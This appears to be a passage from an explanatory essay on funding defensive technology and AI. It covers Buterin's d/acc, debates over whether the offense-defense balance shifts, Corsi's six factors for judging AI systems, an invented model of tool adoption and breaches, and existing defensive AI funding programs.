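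Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a third version called d/acc in 2023 and developed it further in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). The "d" stands for defensive, but also for decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants people to build tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, in physical defense, biology, computer security and protection against deception. This compares technologies by degree, much like asking which side a technology gives the advantage.

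Unlike Bostrom, Buterin adds the condition that the tools should keep people safe whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He argues that whoever holds central control may be the source of the danger. Anthropic's decision to give selected partners early access to Mythos Preview was defensive by his standard but not very decentralized.

None of the three versions needs a strict two-way split, but all need someone who can predict whether a technology will favor offense or defense. Sandberg's examples suggest that this is hard. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber.

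Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and unpredictable. This makes a large language model hard to rate as defensive or offensive, but it matters less to a funder choosing between narrower projects, such as new encryption and a tool for evading antivirus software.

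Funders also have an advantage over treaty negotiators, because a project needs only one of them to say yes. Suppose ten foundations each have a 30 percent chance of recognizing a good protective project. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is about 97 percent. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a protective one, the chance that at least one funds it is about 40 percent. Foundations should therefore share their doubts about risky projects, even if they choose their grants separately.

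### Where favoring defense could go wrong

The most obvious worry is that defensive work also helps attackers, as a published patch does. A funder can accept some help to attackers if defenders gain more, but has to estimate both effects. Designers may also be able to make the work less useful to attackers. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether people could build technologies that work only when used for defense. A tool that searched for flaws only in code its user could prove they maintained would come close, but it would have shut out Calif, the firm that found PHP's flaws without maintaining PHP.

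Another problem is that people will describe their work in whatever terms attract grants. Buterin notes that some people who call their work d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Such mislabeling is easy to spot, but honest disagreement is harder to deal with. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds that well-informed people call the same technology "obviously" defensive and "obviously" offensive. For example, nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back could devastate a country, but their purpose may be to keep anyone from using nuclear weapons.

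The label also changes with what people fear. In 2002 Bostrom thought superintelligence especially worth promoting because it could help people manage other dangers, such as tiny self-replicating machines. He acknowledged that superintelligence was dangerous too, but thought people would have to face its dangers eventually. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential development, though he thinks differential development may turn out to require it. The two also disagree about surveillance. Bostrom listed it among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

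Nielsen worries that basing grants on such labels could create more problems than it solves. He recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds review each line of work regularly. This is sensible and fairly cheap for a funder that makes new grants every year. His recommendation also means that a grant should depend on an explanation of who would use the result and what an attacker could do with it, rather than on the word "defensive" in the application.

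Protection can also embolden the people who have it, as the missile shield showed. This is called risk compensation. If a security tool halves the chance that an intruder gets into any one machine, and a hospital responds by connecting twice as many machines to the internet, it can expect as many break-ins as before. *Notes on risk compensation* sets out this logic without claiming that it applies everywhere, and in some cases it is clearly weak. A hospital that repairs its software, for example, does not become more likely to attack another hospital. But a state that had made its own networks very hard to break into might become readier to attack others, because it would have less to fear from retaliation.

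As Trager's model suggested, making attack only a little harder could also leave states worse off. States do best in that model when defense has a large advantage, because they can then deter attacks with few arms. The risk of making attack only a little harder matters for military projects, but much less for grants that protect hospitals from criminals.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that AI might match human abilities within three years and far exceed them three years later, so there was no time to rely on building defenses alone, and someone also had to slow the dangerous work. He replied with two measures that don't require anyone to tell offensive AI from defensive AI.

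One option is liability, which makes someone pay for the damage an AI system causes. Buterin would hold users liable first, since they decide what to do with the system, but would also include the companies that build or offer it, because many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests holding the owners of hacked equipment liable, to give them a reason to secure it. That could penalize a small clinic that had done its best to secure its equipment, so a government would have to decide what level of care is reasonable.

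If liability were not enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Nobody could authorize one chip without authorizing them all, which would make it hard for armies to exempt themselves. The scheme avoids classifying AI capabilities, but unlike funding, it would need international agreement. It would also stop everyone's AI, including hospitals'. Buterin calls both liability and the computing cut stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now.

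### Has the balance ever shifted for long?

All this assumes that technology can change how easy it is to attack. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that it often does. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet computer attacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable change in biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of people who died in war varied greatly from year to year but showed almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok thinks anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

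His tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to secure their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier may therefore help and hurt both sides.

Critics reply with cases where the balance clearly moved. Castles protected their owners until cannons could destroy the walls, and machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War. NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes history as "a constantly shifting balance between offense and defense". Such shifts could be real and still leave no trend in deaths if each one is eventually reversed, though people who live through one could still suffer from it.

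War deaths are also a poor measure of how easy it is to attack. They depend on how often governments choose to fight, and a country that expects to lose quickly may surrender with few deaths. They are also little help in judging how much harm individuals can do. Explosives and rapid-fire guns have greatly increased the number of people that one person can kill, even if the balance between armies has stayed the same. Tabarrok's explanation is weakest for individual attackers, because someone who releases a disease may have no territory or network to defend. Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, still agrees with him that the question is a crux in the debate over whether people could defend themselves against a hostile AI.

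*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* offers a better reason to expect stability. The more a new weapon threatens to destroy, the more its targets can afford to spend on stopping it. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the ships it saves, so it will not simply lose all its carriers.

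This is a good argument, but if the balance stays stable because defenders keep paying to restore it, the argument supports funding defense. A navy can pay to protect its carriers, but a small hospital may not be able to afford protection even if it would be worth the money to its patients. The countermeasure may also arrive years after the weapon, and Bostrom wanted to close that gap.

Past attempts to forecast changes in the offense-defense balance often failed, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. Funders therefore have reason to prefer projects that would be useful under several forecasts, such as cleaning indoor air, which also prevents ordinary infections.

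### Judging one technology at a time

Corsi and colleagues define offensive and defensive AI in a way that lets one system be both. They propose six factors, each with two parts, for judging how a system will affect society, and illustrate them with AI that can both produce and detect disinformation.

| Factor | Its two parts | In the disinformation example |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw capability** | The range of tasks the system can do, and how well it does them | Medical expertise makes false health advice more convincing, but helps detect subtle errors |
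| **Access and control** | Who can use it, and how precisely they can direct it | Free access lets anyone mass-produce falsehoods, and detailed instructions make them more targeted |
| **Adaptability** | How easily people can modify it, and transfer what it has learned to other systems | Attackers can remove its filters, while defenders can adapt it to new tactics |
| **Release and spread** | How much the developer controls distribution, and how easily the system fits into other products | A developer can watch for misuse of an online service, but not of a model people have downloaded |
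| **Safeguards** | Technical limits, and monitoring | Training can discourage false content, and unusually heavy use can reveal a campaign |
| **Social and political context** | International tensions, and the strength of regulation | An election in an unstable country gives foreign governments a motive, while labeling rules help readers |

The factors interact. For instance, tight access control can limit both the harm and the good that a very capable system does. Corsi and colleagues also think attackers often start with an advantage, because using an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. But they expect the result to vary by field, so a system could help attackers in one and defenders in another.

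The list is useful because five of its six factors depend at least partly on decisions by developers, users and governments, which a funder may be able to influence. Only the first factor is purely about what the AI system can do. But Corsi and colleagues have not yet given the factors numbers or weights, so two evaluators could agree on all twelve parts and still disagree about whether to fund the system. They suggest developing measurable indicators and simulating how the factors affect each other.

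### An invented example of adoption

A funder could estimate how many defenders will use a tool. In an invented example, organizations face 1,000 attacks a year and 10 percent succeed, causing 100 breaches. A new AI tool then helps both sides. Attackers use it to increase the number of attacks by 20 percent, to 1,200. Defenders who adopt it cut the success rate of attacks against them from 10 to 5 percent. Attackers target organizations with and without the tool at the same rate.

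| Share of organizations that adopt the tool | Breaches among adopters | Breaches among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| **30%** | 18 | 84 | 102 |
| **One third** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| **60%** | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| **100%** | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If *a* is the share that adopts the tool, the number of breaches is 1,200 × (0.10 × (1 − *a*) + 0.05 × *a*), or 120 − 60*a*. That equals the original 100 when *a* is one third. The tool is harmful at 30 percent adoption and protective at 60 percent, although its design and capabilities are the same, so an inspector could not tell from examining it whether it was harmful or protective.

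The break-even point depends heavily on how much the tool helps attackers. If it let them launch 50 percent more attacks instead of 20 percent more, two thirds of organizations would have to adopt it before breaches fell below 100. If it doubled the attacks, even universal adoption would only bring breaches back to 100.

The total also doesn't show that organizations without the tool are worse off. At 60 percent adoption, they have 48 breaches, whereas the same organizations would have had 40 before the tool existed. Many of them may be the organizations that repair slowly and were already at risk. The result would be worse if attackers could tell who had the tool and avoided them. If all 1,200 attacks fell on organizations without it, there would be 120 breaches at any level of adoption short of 100 percent.

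A funder could therefore do more good by paying to install an existing tool than by paying for a better one. In the example, raising adoption from 30 to 60 percent prevents 18 breaches. If adoption stays at 30 percent, improving the tool to cut the success rate to 4 percent instead of 5 prevents fewer than 4 breaches. Differential access could also help by letting defenders adopt the tool before attackers have it. Buterin's proposal to hold the owners of hacked equipment liable could help too, if it persuaded more of them to protect themselves.

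### Paying for defense

Several programs already put money or computing power into defensive AI without having to settle whether finding flaws is offensive. They choose what to support in different ways. DARPA held a competition and planted flaws so that it could score the entrants. In 2026 OpenAI's program paid for an audit of PHP, where one repair can protect a large share of the world's websites. Anthropic's Project Glasswing selected users.

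Startup programs choose people before projects. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, introduced its interview with Buterin by inviting listeners to apply to "def/acc at EF", a program run by the startup investor Entrepreneur First. A startup needs customers, and finding them is a useful test of whether anyone will adopt its tool. But customers pay mostly for their own protection, so this approach suits software for banks better than free repairs to code that everyone uses.

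Buterin wants other ways to pay for such public goods, and describes problems with some earlier ones. In quadratic funding, which gives extra weight to projects with many small donors, applicants had to campaign for support, and obscure but essential software got little money. Expert panels made popularity matter less but favored applicants with friends on the panel.

His own design, deep funding, asks jurors to make small comparisons, such as which of two software projects contributed more to a secure web browser, and by how much. Buterin prefers this to asking what a project is worth to humanity, because people answer such broad questions badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Jurors judge only a random sample of the comparisons, competing AI models fill in the rest, and the system gives the most weight to the models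 that best match the jurors.

Deep funding could help a foundation find neglected software that many defenders rely on. But it measures how much a project contributed to something valuable, without subtracting how much the project helps attackers. A foundation that used deep funding for defensive AI would have to ask jurors separately about the help to attackers, which they might find much harder to judge.

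So far, these programs have mostly counted flaws found or repaired, not breaches prevented. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access to Mythos Preview is closer to what a funder needs because it also included signs of attacks. To calculate the break-even point for a real tool, a program would also have to record how many organizations installed the repairs, how often attackers broke into those organizations and into the rest, and whether attacks increased.
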